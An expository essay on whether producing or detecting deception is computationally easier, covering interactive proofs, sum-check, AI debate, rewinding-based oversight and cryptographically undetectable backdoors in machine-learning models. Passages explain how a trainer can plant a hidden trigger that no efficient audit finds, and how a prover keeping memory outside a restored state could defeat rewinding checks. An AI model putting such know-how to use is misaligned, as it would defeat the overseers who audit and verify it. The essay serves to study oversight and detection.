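# Whether producing or detecting deception is computationally easier

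## The contest between a deceiver and an auditor

People increasingly rely on AI systems for answers they cannot easily check, and they run models whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Both leave room for deception. A system may make a false claim, or it may behave well in every test and badly on some rare input that its builder chose in advance. The deceiver is the party that makes the false claim or hides the behaviour, whether that is the AI system or its builder. The auditor tries to tell whether a claim is false or a system hides a behaviour. Does growing computing power help the deceiver or the auditor?

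Two branches of theoretical computer science seem to give opposite answers. Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems need, have shown that a checker with little computing power can often verify the claims of a party with far more. Cryptographers, who build systems around problems that take too much computation to solve, have shown that a model can contain behaviour that no efficient test reveals. Part of the disagreement comes from treating tasks of quite different difficulty as one.

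### Checking a claim, finding a flaw, auditing a system

Suppose an AI system reports that a program has a bug and supplies an input that crashes it. The auditor can check the claim by running the program on that input. This takes little work, however long the system searched for the bug, because the claim came with evidence.

Finding a flaw is harder than confirming one that someone has pointed out. A long argument can reach a false conclusion through one bad step among thousands, and an auditor who would recognise that step still has to locate it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue before a human judge, each with an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. They place pointing out flaws a level of difficulty above judging answers, and they note that flaws can have flaws of their own. In their example, Bali looks like a better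 holiday than Alaska until one debater objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the other rebuts this by mentioning a two-week express service. Each of those flaws is easy to state once someone has noticed it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a harder case, the obfuscated argument, in which the honest debater can only guess where the error lies and so cannot show it to the judge.

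An auditor who must decide whether a whole system hides a behaviour has even less to work with, because the only claim to check is that nothing is hidden anywhere in it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on applications held back from training, and the firm would struggle to cheat on that measurement. But the firm could also have built in a backdoor, a hidden change to the model's behaviour that lets anyone secure approval by altering the last few digits of the requested amount. Spot checks on ordinary applications would miss the backdoor, and the firm could sell the trick to customers.

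A theorem about one of these jobs does not necessarily apply to the others. For example, a bank that could verify every proof it received might still not know what its loan model does on an untested input.

### What makes a problem easy or hard

Multiplying 101 by 103 takes a few seconds with a pencil and gives 10,403. Finding the factors of 10,403 takes a search. Someone who tries the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) makes 25 failed divisions before reaching 101. But anyone given the two factors can confirm them with a single multiplication.

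A phone does either job instantly at this size, but the difference matters for larger numbers. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes roughly n² small steps, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. Trial division on an n-digit number may test up to 10^(n/2) candidates, so two extra digits multiply the work by ten. A 100-digit number may require up to 10⁵⁰ candidates. A running time is polynomial if it is bounded by some fixed power of the input's length, and exponential if the length appears in the exponent. Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient when it runs in polynomial time.

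Much better factoring methods than trial division exist, though none that anyone has published for ordinary computers runs in polynomial time. The best of them for large numbers is the general number field sieve, whose cost grows more slowly than an exponential and faster than any polynomial. In September 2026 Eric Lu, of the company Cognition, used it to factor a 260-digit number from an old public challenge. The computation consumed about 4,900 GPU-days, worth some $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). Checking the result means multiplying two numbers, which a laptop does in far less than a second. The 2,048-bit keys common in RSA, the encryption scheme that depends on this gap, run to about 617 digits, and at that length the search is infeasible by known ordinary methods. (A large enough quantum computer could do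 it; nobody has built one.)

Multiplying two large primes is therefore a standard candidate for a one-way function, meaning a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. It is only a candidate because nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. The definition is limited to typical outputs because some numbers are easy to factor. Half of all whole numbers are even, and anyone can find the factor 2, so cryptographers pick both primes at random and make both of them large. Late in November 2026, rumours spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. The Anthropic paper that followed did not concern RSA, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reported, and neither company has published such an algorithm.

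Even a true version of the rumour might have changed little in practice. ilSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA?* (2026) considers a hypothetical algorithm that needs n¹⁰ operations for an n-bit number. For a 2,048-bit key, that is about 1.3 × 10³³ operations, which would take 41 million years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ per second. In the theorems, "efficient" describes how the number of operations grows with input size, so an auditor with a limited budget also has to check how many operations the actual input requires.

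Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions into classes by what it takes to answer them:

- **P** contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a witness, a short piece of evidence that makes the answer quick to check. "Does 10,403 have a factor between 2 and 102?" has the witness 101.
- **coNP** is the mirror image, where the "no" answers have witnesses. "Does this program behave properly on every input of this length?" belongs here, since one bad input settles the matter against the program.
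- **PSPACE** contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It includes all of P, NP and coNP.

Counting primes is an example of the kind of problem PSPACE includes. A computer can quickly test whether any one number is prime, but there are 2ⁿ numbers of up to n bits. As Irving and colleagues point out, a program can loop through them all and keep a running count, which takes enormous time but very little memory.

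The coNP case is difficult for auditors because a single bad input would refute the claim that a program always behaves well, but it is much less obvious what short evidence would confirm it. Cook asks in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, "how do you know whether you've looked hard enough?" For some problems, mathematicians can produce a certificate that no solution exists, but nobody knows of one for others.

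P ≠ NP, the claim that some answers are easy to check but hard to find, is a conjecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that many regard it as the most fundamental conjecture in theoretical computer science. In November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this result does not by itself settle whether P equals NP. If P equalled NP, one-way functions could not exist, and an efficient search could find anything whose concealment depended on them.

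### Who proves, who verifies, and what the auditor may see

A witness is the simplest kind of proof. More generally, a proof system has a powerful but untrusted prover and a weak verifier that checks the prover's claims. The two may exchange many messages, and the verifier may choose its questions at random. The system must satisfy completeness, which means that a prover can get a true claim accepted, and soundness, which means that a false claim almost never passes, whatever the prover does.

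Repeated checks can make a false claim very unlikely to survive. If it survives one round with probability one half, it survives twenty independent rounds with probability below one in a million. In the strongest proof systems, soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, so more computers would not help a deceiver. A verifier can also use several provers without trusting any of them. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a verifier who trusts neither of two rival provers and relies on their rivalry to bring out the right answer.

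Some questions, such as whether a person would approve of a plan, cannot be answered with a formula. Theorists handle them with an oracle, a source of answers that an algorithm can query but cannot inspect. In work on AI oversight, the oracle often represents human judgement. Irving and colleagues use a simpler model, replacing the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm that reads a statement and returns true or false. They describe the resulting theorems as analogies, and only experiments can show whether real people judge as reliably.

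Auditors also differ in how much of the suspect system they can see. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and read the answers, which amounts to treating the model as an oracle. With white-box access, the auditor receives the model's full description, including its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues let their white-box auditor see the training data too, and restrict only its running time. A white-box auditor can run every black-box test and many others, so a behaviour that white-box tests miss is better hidden than one that only black-box tests miss.

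### Measuring what a test reveals

Suppose the auditor receives a model from one of two sources, an honest training procedure or a deceiver's altered version of it. A test A examines the model and outputs "deceptive" or "honest". Its distinguishing advantage is

Advantage(A) = | Pr[A outputs "deceptive" on a deceptive system] − Pr[A outputs "deceptive" on an honest system] |

A test that flags 70% of deceptive systems and 20% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.5, the absolute difference between the two rates. A test that flags everything catches every deceptive system but has an advantage of zero, so a detection rate alone doesn't show whether a test can distinguish deceptive systems from honest ones. The difference is taken as an absolute value because a test that is reliably wrong becomes a good test when the auditor reverses its verdicts. If a system is equally likely to be deceptive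 or honest, an auditor who follows the test is right with probability one half plus half the advantage, or 75% in the first example.

Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if, as the security parameter n (roughly, the size of the hidden key) grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², and one over any other polynomial. An auditor who could draw fresh models from the same source could amplify a larger advantage by repeating the test. For example, an advantage of 1/n would become near certainty after about n² repetitions, up to a constant factor, which is feasible. No polynomial number of repetitions can do the same for a negligible advantage.

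Statistical indistinguishability requires the same bound to hold against every test, no matter how long the test takes to run. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims this stronger property for a backdoor in a neural network, even against an auditor with white-box access.

Against computational indistinguishability, the auditor could in principle win with enough time or a better algorithm, and the deceiver is betting that neither will arrive. New research can make that bet riskier. One of the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues construct relies on certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems with extra algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026),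 a statement by a group of cryptographers, the security of schemes based on such problems would now grow much more slowly with their size than experts had believed, although at current sizes the attack requires vastly more computation than older ones. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without that structure, which are the kind the backdoor uses. No such advance would help against statistical indistinguishability, because the sources differ too little for any test to exploit.

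### The same gap on either side

Finding a factor of a large number can be much harder than checking one, and this difference can help either the deceiver or the auditor. Suppose a powerful AI system claims that some 617-digit number has a factor between 1 and a stated limit. The system sends the factor, and the auditor checks it by division. If no such factor exists, no amount of computing power will produce one, so in this case the difference protects the auditor.

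Suppose a deceiver multiplies two large primes and keeps the primes secret. The deceiver then writes a program that contains the product and behaves normally unless someone enters one of the primes. Either prime is a trigger, an input that activates the hidden behaviour. An auditor with black-box access will keep seeing normal answers, because only two of more than 10⁶⁰⁰ possible inputs are triggers. An auditor with white-box access can read the product and the code that checks inputs against it, and so learn that something is hidden, but it cannot find a trigger without factoring the product. Cryptographers have found subtler constructions that conceal even the existence of the hidden branch.

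The gap benefits whoever holds the factors, who can reveal them as evidence or keep them as a key. Faster computers for everyone would not close it by themselves, because the holder can add digits with little extra computation, while the computation needed to find the factors grows much faster.

Complexity theorists argue that a weak auditor, or "verifier," can detect false claims by a far stronger "prover" under the right rules of exchange, because a false claim will then fail some check that the verifier can carry out. Irving and colleagues hope the same is true of debates between AI systems, and they propose testing the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

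Cryptographers argue that, under standard hardness assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a behaviour that no efficient test will reveal. For some kinds of model, they argue, this holds even for tests that read every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor.

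## The case for the auditor: proofs that are cheap to check

A weak verifier can check a far stronger prover's claim that a large number is composite if the prover supplies a factor. Many claims have no such witness. Suppose a prover claims that exactly 12 inputs crash a program. It can list 12 crashing inputs, and the verifier can try each one, but the list doesn't rule out a thirteenth. Complexity theorists found that a verifier can check claims like this by asking the prover randomly chosen questions.

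### Questions the prover cannot predict

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and independently Babai, introduced these interactive proofs in the 1980s. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) states the standard definition. Completeness means that the verifier accepts an honest proof of a true statement with probability 1, and soundness means that it accepts a false statement with probability at most some small δ. Both probabilities are taken over only the verifier's random choices.

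Without those random choices, the conversation would add nothing. If the verifier's questions followed a fixed rule, the prover could work out the whole conversation beforehand and send it as a single document, which would be an ordinary witness.

### The sum-check protocol

Around 1990 Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised a protocol for checking very long sums. The prover and verifier both know a polynomial g in n variables, and the prover claims to know the sum of g over all 2ⁿ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1. They do all arithmetic modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p.

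1. The prover leaves the first variable open, sums g over all the others, and sends the result, a polynomial s₁ in one variable.
2. The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) equals the claimed total. If it does, the verifier draws a random number r₁ between 0 and p − 1 and sends it to the prover.
3. The prover must now defend a smaller claim, that g with its first variable set to r₁ sums to s₁(r₁). The two parties repeat the steps for the next variable.
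4. After n rounds every variable has a value. The verifier computes g(r₁, …, rₙ) without help and compares it with the prover's last claim.

Take g(x, y) = xy + 2x with p = 101. Its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 0, 2 and 3, so the true total is 5. An honest prover sends g(x,0) + g(x,1) = 2x + 3x = 5x. The verifier checks that the values of 5x at 0 and 1 add up to 5, then draws, say, 7. The prover must now show that g(7,0) + g(7,1) = 35, so it sends g(7, y) = 7y + 14. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 35 (14 + 21), then draws 20. At y = 20, the prover's line gives 154, which is 53 modulo 101. The verifier computes g(7, 20) directly, also gets 53, and accepts.

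Suppose the prover claims that the total is 6. It can't send 5x, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 5. It has to send a different line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, such as 4x + 1. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, and these two meet at x = 1. If the verifier draws 1, which has probability 1/101, the prover goes undetected, because its claim about the smaller sum is now true and it can answer honestly from there.

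If the verifier draws 7, the prover's line gives 29 while the true value is 35. To defend this new false claim, the prover needs a line in y whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 29, such as y + 14. That line meets the true one, 7y + 14, only at y = 0. If the verifier then draws 20, the prover's line gives 34, the verifier's own calculation gives 53, and the verifier rejects. Over the two rounds, the probability that the verifier accepts the false claim is at most 2/101, or about 2%. More computing power would not improve the prover's odds, because the prover must send each line before it learns the next draw.

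Adding the four terms directly would have been easier for the verifier in this example, but the protocol saves work on larger sums. A sum over 100 variables has about 10³⁰ terms, but the verifier reads only 100 short polynomials and evaluates g once. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so the verifier accepts a false claim after all n rounds with probability at most nd/p. If g has degree at most 10 in each of 100 variables and p is just above 2¹⁰⁰, that probability is less than one in 10²⁷. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) proves the protocol's security properties in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line.

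### From sums to everything in PSPACE

Sums of polynomials may seem far from questions about programs, but logic translates easily into arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. Suppose a programmer writes out a program's behaviour as a logical formula that is true exactly when an input crashes it. The matching polynomial equals 1 on every crashing input and 0 on every other, so its sum is the number of crashing inputs. (The prime p has to be larger than 2ⁿ, or a large count could wrap around to a small one.)

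A prover can therefore show, by answering random questions, that exactly 12 inputs crash the program, or that none do. The claim that none do is a coNP claim, and nobody knows how to give short written proofs of such claims in general.

Adi Shamir extended the method to all of PSPACE. The hardest questions in that class alternate between "there is" and "for every", such as whether a player has a move such that, for every reply, there is a further move that wins. "For every" becomes a product of two values, and "there is" becomes the arithmetic version of "or". Each step can double the degree of the polynomial, so the prover's messages would soon become too long to read. One remedy is to add rounds that replace x² with x, which is harmless because the two are equal at 0 and 1.

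The result is IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of questions with interactive proofs and PSPACE is the class of questions an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. Every question in IP is also in PSPACE, because such an algorithm can work through every possible conversation and calculate the best odds any prover could have of convincing the verifier.

The strongest version of the auditor's case is that a verifier with modest resources can check the answers of a prover with unlimited resources to any question in PSPACE, with as small a chance of error as required. Engineers have begun to use the idea in software verification. *iSMC* (2026) adds interactive certification to a symbolic model checker, a tool for determining whether a design can ever reach a forbidden state.

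### Reading a few bits of a very long proof

A verifier can do even more with two provers who cannot talk to each other. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) repeats the comparison, made by the model's inventors, of the provers to suspects trying to cover up a crime, whose stories the verifier can check against each other. Two such provers can convince a verifier of the result of any computation of T steps. The verifier needs slightly more than the time it takes to read the input, plus time that grows only with a power of log T, which is 100 for a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

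The written counterpart is the probabilistically checkable proof, where the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen bits. Spot checks are nearly useless on an ordinary proof, because one bad line among a million invalidates the whole argument, and a reader who samples a hundred lines will almost certainly miss it. A probabilistically checkable proof uses an error-correcting code to spread each piece of information across the whole text, so any attempted proof of a false statement has faults in a large share of the places the verifier might look.

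*Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* describes how researchers reduced the number of bits a verifier must read from a proof. An early verifier for NP read about log n × log log n bits, where n is the length of the input. The PCP theorem, which followed soon after, reduced this to a fixed number of bits, however long the proof. The verifier always accepts a correct proof and accepts a bogus one with probability at most one half, which can be lowered by repeating the check.

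The guarantee depends on the prover fixing the entire text before the verifier chooses where to look. A prover who supplied each bit on request could adjust later answers to fit earlier questions. To prevent this, the verifier can ask a second, isolated prover for some of the same bits, or the prover can first send a short cryptographic hash of the whole text. The prover can't feasibly find a different text that matches the hash later.

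### Honest provers with ordinary budgets

IP = PSPACE allows the honest prover unlimited computing power, and for the hardest questions the prover may need exponential time, which no AI system has. A useful protocol must also let an honest prover succeed with not much more computation than doing the work takes.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed such a protocol for delegated computation, in which a weak party gives a job to a strong one and wants proof that the result is right. They represent the job as a circuit, with simple logical operations arranged in layers. The prover starts with a claim about the output layer. Sum-check reduces this to a claim about the layer below, and the process repeats down to the input, which the verifier can read. According to the summary by Chen and colleagues, the honest prover's time is polynomial in the number of operations, S. The verifier's time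 grows with the length of the input plus the number of layers, ignoring factors that are powers of log S. The protocol is sound even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power.

The number of layers determines how much work the verifier saves. A computation that runs many steps in parallel has few layers and is quick to check, but a long chain of dependent steps leaves the verifier with almost as much work as it would have without the prover. The prover's extra work can be small. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) gives the overhead as a factor of about log S for the original protocol and a constant factor for a later version by Justin Thaler.

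Designers who only need protection against polynomial-time provers can use cryptographic hashing to make the proofs even shorter. Blockchain companies already use such proofs, though the proofs' security depends on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard.

All these protocols prove that a particular program, run on a particular input, produces a particular output. Applied to a neural network, such a proof would show that an answer came from a certain set of weights, but not that the answer was true. A customer could use it to catch a supplier who had substituted a cheaper model.

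### Models trained to prove their answers

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy as an average over many inputs, which doesn't guarantee a correct answer on the one input a user cares about. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) instead train a model to give an answer and then prove to a fixed verification algorithm that the answer is correct.

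As a test case, Amit and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to compute the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and prove its answers. Suppose the model outputs 18 for 252 and 198. The verifier can check by division that 18 divides both. To rule out anything larger, the model can supply the numbers 4 and −5, which satisfy 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left side, and therefore 18, so it can't be larger than 18.

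Training affects only completeness. The model learns to prove most correct answers but may fail to prove some. Soundness comes from the verification algorithm and holds for every input and every model, including one trained to deceive. A user who accepts only proven answers therefore needs to trust the short verification algorithm and can treat the model as an adversary. Slides for an MIT course list two ways to train such models. In transcript learning, the model imitates conversations that the verifier accepted. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model generates its own proofs and receives a reward when the verifier accepts.

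The approach works only for tasks that already have a verification algorithm. These include much of mathematics and some of programming, but nobody has written an algorithm for judging whether a legal contract is fair or a research plan is wise.

### When the computation has to consult a person

Theorists represent judgements like these with an oracle, and the sum-check protocol has a problem when the computation contains one. In the last step, the verifier evaluates g at a random point such as (7, 20), even though the original problem involved only zeros and ones. If g is xy + 2x, this takes one line of arithmetic. But if part of g is a person's answer to a question, and x and y are bits of that question, the person can't supply a value at (7, 20), because each bit of a question must be 0 or 1.

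A theorem relativizes if it remains true when every party can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, and a simple example suggests that a more elaborate protocol cannot fix this in general. Suppose a computation asks an oracle a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. One false answer reverses the result. A verifier that checks a thousand answers at random will miss a single false one 99.9% of the time, and if the answers follow no pattern, no other way of choosing which ones to check works better. Chen and colleagues credit Barbara, Chiesa and Guan with a 2025 proof that no efficient protocol can verify every computation that uses an oracle.

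In 2025, Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall, writing for the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. People can answer questions about an AI system's work, but nobody can write a person's judgement as a formula and evaluate it at points outside its normal inputs. This rule is persuasive for work that only people can judge, but it is too strict for tasks with a formal definition of success, where the greatest-common-divisor model already gives a useful guarantee without an oracle.

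Debate avoids the barrier by adding a rival prover, but it assumes that one of the two argues for the truth. Two papers from 2026 keep a single untrusted prover and restrict the computation instead.

### Spot checks on robust computations

The odd-or-even example is hopeless because a single wrong answer changes the result. Chen and colleagues consider computations that tolerate some wrong answers. They argue that any sensible procedure built on human judgement should do so, since people make mistakes. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

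The exact definition has to deal with questions that depend on earlier answers. Suppose the computation C, on input x, asks the oracle O a total of N questions. Let w be any list of N claimed answers, and let qⱼ(w) be the j-th question that C asks if it receives the answers in w. Then C is ε-robust on x if, for every such list,

(number of j with wⱼ ≠ O(qⱼ(w))) ≤ εN  implies  C(x, w) = C^O(x),

where C(x, w) is the output based on the claimed answers and C^O(x) is the output based on the oracle's real ones. If one early mistake sends the computation down a different path, the later answers count as correct as long as they are correct for the new questions. The output must survive the detour.

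Robustness makes spot checks effective. In the faster of the two protocols for robust computations, the prover runs the whole computation, records every question and answer, and commits to the record with a hash. It then proves that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output. Existing proof systems can handle this step because the answers are now data and no oracle is involved. The verifier then picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the oracle those questions itself. If the claimed output is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong, and the chance of missing all of them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), or about 14%. Repeating the protocol reduces this chance further. For ε = 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions per run, whether the full computation needs ten thousand or ten million.

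Chen and colleagues also give a version without cryptography that is sound against provers with unlimited computing power, but the verifier's running time still grows with the size of the computation. A third protocol needs only one query, but it drops robustness and requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial. A standard method converts a database into such a polynomial, but there is no obvious way to do the same for a person.

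The weak point is that many real tasks may not be robust. Chen and colleagues motivate their work with a long legal contract in which a human must approve every passage. That task is not robust, because a single bad passage should change the verdict. They suggest redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority, but this does not help much here. If a contract has 1,000 passages and 11 people judge each one, changing six of the 11,000 answers can reverse the verdict. ε is then below 1/1,800, and the verifier needs more than 3,600 questions to check a contract that one person could review with 1,000. Spot checks suit verdicts that depend on the overall balance of many judgements, but a deceiver who can choose where to put the harm would put it in one clause.

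The protocols also treat the oracle's answers as correct. If people misjudge a passage because the AI system wrote it to mislead them, the verifier will confirm a verdict that follows from their mistake.

### Rewinding the prover

In the cryptographic protocol, the hash stops the prover from changing its record after it sees the questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) can achieve the same thing because the prover is software. A verifier that controls the machine can save the prover's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The prover doesn't remember the first question when it answers the second, so its answers must all come from one fixed record, as if it had written out the whole text in advance.

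The prover still runs the computation and proves that its recorded answers lead to the claimed output, and the verifier still checks a random sample of those answers against the oracle. For an ε-robust computation, the verifier makes O(1/ε) oracle queries, or at most a constant times 1/ε. The prover's running time is roughly proportional to the size of the computation. For a general circuit, the verifier must first read the full description, but it can do this once and reuse the result for many inputs. The protocol needs no cryptographic assumptions, and unlimited computing power does not help a cheating prover.

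| Protocol | What it requires | Verifier's oracle queries | Provers it protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, without cryptography | Robust computation | About d/ε, where d is the number of levels of dependent questions | All |
| Chen and colleagues, with hashing | Robust computation, secure hash function | About 1/ε | Those limited to polynomial time |
| Chen and colleagues, low-degree oracle | Oracle that is a low-degree polynomial, a hard lattice problem | 1 | Those limited to polynomial time |
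| Guan and colleagues | Robust computation, control of the prover's machine | About 1/ε | All that the verifier can fully rewind |

Guan and colleagues tested how much work their protocol takes on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses a digit from six of the image's nonzero pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and checked whether most of its guesses matched a proposed digit. The researchers used 50 images and increased the number of views from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

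The verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries across this whole range and had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. The query count barely changed because it depends on ε, which stayed close to 0.31. If 31% of the recorded answers are wrong, 77 random checks will all miss them less than once in two trillion attempts, however long the record is.

The savings in time were more modest. The verifier became faster than running the computation directly at about seven million views, and at 67 million it took 12% as long. The prover took about 60 times as long as the computation. Guan and colleagues point out that these figures probably understate the benefit for realistic uses, because they had stored the classifier's answers in a table and each lookup took almost no time. If every query meant paying an expert, cutting 67 million queries to 80 would matter far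 more than the prover's extra computing time.

The experiment is still a long way from overseeing an AI system. Guan and colleagues chose images whose smallest circuits had an ε of at least 1/8, so the results don't show how common robustness is, even among handwritten digits. They picked the views at random, while a deceiver would pick misleading ones. They also acknowledge that the verifier didn't need a prover for this task, since it could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol becomes necessary when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose its next questions, and the test computations did neither.

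Rewinding is sound only if a cheating prover cannot keep any memory outside the state that the verifier restores. A model that can write to a file or send a message to another copy of itself could leave a note about the first question and read it before answering the second. The saved state must also include the prover's source of randomness. A laboratory that runs its own model on an isolated machine could plausibly meet these conditions, although each restoration means copying the model's state, work that Guan and colleagues do not count. A customer who uses the model over the internet cannot rewind it.

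## The case for the auditor: two AIs arguing before a weak judge

A judge checking a single untrusted prover doesn't have to rely on a truthful party, but its spot checks will probably miss one bad clause in a long contract. If a second AI reads the whole contract and points to that clause, the judge only has to examine one passage.

In the debates that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. The debate is zero-sum, and neither system is assigned a side, so both may give the same answer. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and whether that is true depends on how much computation the refutation takes.

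### From NP to PSPACE

Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm H stands in for the human judge. If H must answer a question q alone, it can handle only questions in P. If an AI system may supply a witness, H can handle questions in NP. Debate lets H handle even more questions because Bob can reply to whatever Alice offers. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Statements before the judge decides | What has to be true for Alice to win | Class of questions |
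|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, which contains NP and coNP |
| A polynomial number | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

In a debate of two statements, Alice wins only if there is a statement she can make that holds up for every possible reply. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition, and the hardest questions in PSPACE are long alternations of the two.

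Counting primes shows how a weak judge can catch a false claim. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must say how many are in each half of the range, with the two counts adding up to seven. She says four below 8, which is right, and three from 8 to 15, which is wrong. Bob challenges the upper half, so Alice has to split it again. She says one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the second group, where the only prime is 13. Alice now says that there is one prime in 12 and 13 and another in 14 and 15. Bob challenges the last pair, Alice has to call one of the two prime, and the judge can see that 14 is divisible by 2 and 15 by 3.

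If Alice's total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, so an honest Bob can always name a false half. He has none to name if her total is true and she splits it truthfully. There are 2ⁿ numbers of up to n bits, but n splits narrow the dispute to a single number, so the judge does some addition and tests that one number.

A person may not be as reliable as H, the judge in the formal model. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their dispute to a single inference, and the judge follows its logic without knowing what the terms mean. The researchers expect readers to find this unsettling, because a liar might hide a flaw in a sentence that only looks logical.

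A more basic problem is that Bob has to know which half is wrong. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which for 200-bit numbers is about 2¹⁰⁰, far more than any computer could perform. The theorem avoids this by giving both debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues note that the debaters should be about equally strong, and training two copies of one model would achieve that. But equal strength doesn't help Bob if refuting Alice's lie takes vastly more computation than constructing it.

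### An honest side with a limited budget

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, which appeared at a machine learning conference in 2024, limit the honest debater to efficient computation and let the liar use any amount. They represent human judgement as an oracle. The simplest version of their protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation that leads to her answer, including her prediction of each human judgement it needs.
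2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

If Alice's answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by redoing the steps in order. If her answer is true and she has worked honestly, every step Bob could name will pass. For a computation of T steps, the honest side needs on the order of T log T steps, and the number of human queries does not grow with T. A liar gains nothing from having far more computing power, because the lie must appear in a finished text that the other side has enough computing power to read.

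Debate solves the contract problem that spot checks can't. Alice predicts a lawyer's verdict on each of 1,000 passages, Bob names the passage where her prediction is wrong, and a lawyer reads only that passage. As in any debate, one of the two has to be arguing for the truth.

People disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to oracles that answer with some randomness. Their example is a review of research on caffeine and learning that excludes studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice might predict that three-quarters of people would call a study flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people and compares their answers with her prediction.

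Randomness gives a dishonest debater another way to deceive the judge. Irving and colleagues had pointed out that Alice could choose the outcome of each chance event separately, so that every step looked plausible but the whole sequence was extremely improbable, like a hundred fair coins all landing heads. In the newer protocol, each debater supplies a random number without seeing the other's, and the two numbers together determine the outcome. Neither debater can steer the result as long as the other chooses its number honestly.

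The guarantee now depends on how sensitive the computation is to its human answers. If shifting the probability of each human answer by one percentage point moves the probability of the final result by less than K points, the number of human queries grows with K². In the worst case, K is as large as the number of steps, and the protocol saves no human queries. Even for K = 1, the protocol as written takes about 20 million samples of human judgement at the disputed step. That number doesn't grow with the number of steps, and a tighter analysis could probably reduce it.

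The larger problem is that Alice has to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post that accompanies the research, explains why this may be impractical. An AI system might reach an answer in relatively few steps by using patterns it learned from an enormous amount of data, while an argument that people could check might need polynomially more steps. If the number of steps is squared, an answer that took the system a million steps requires a written argument of a trillion steps.

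Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and they acknowledge that this may overestimate the AI systems.

### How much the judge has to read

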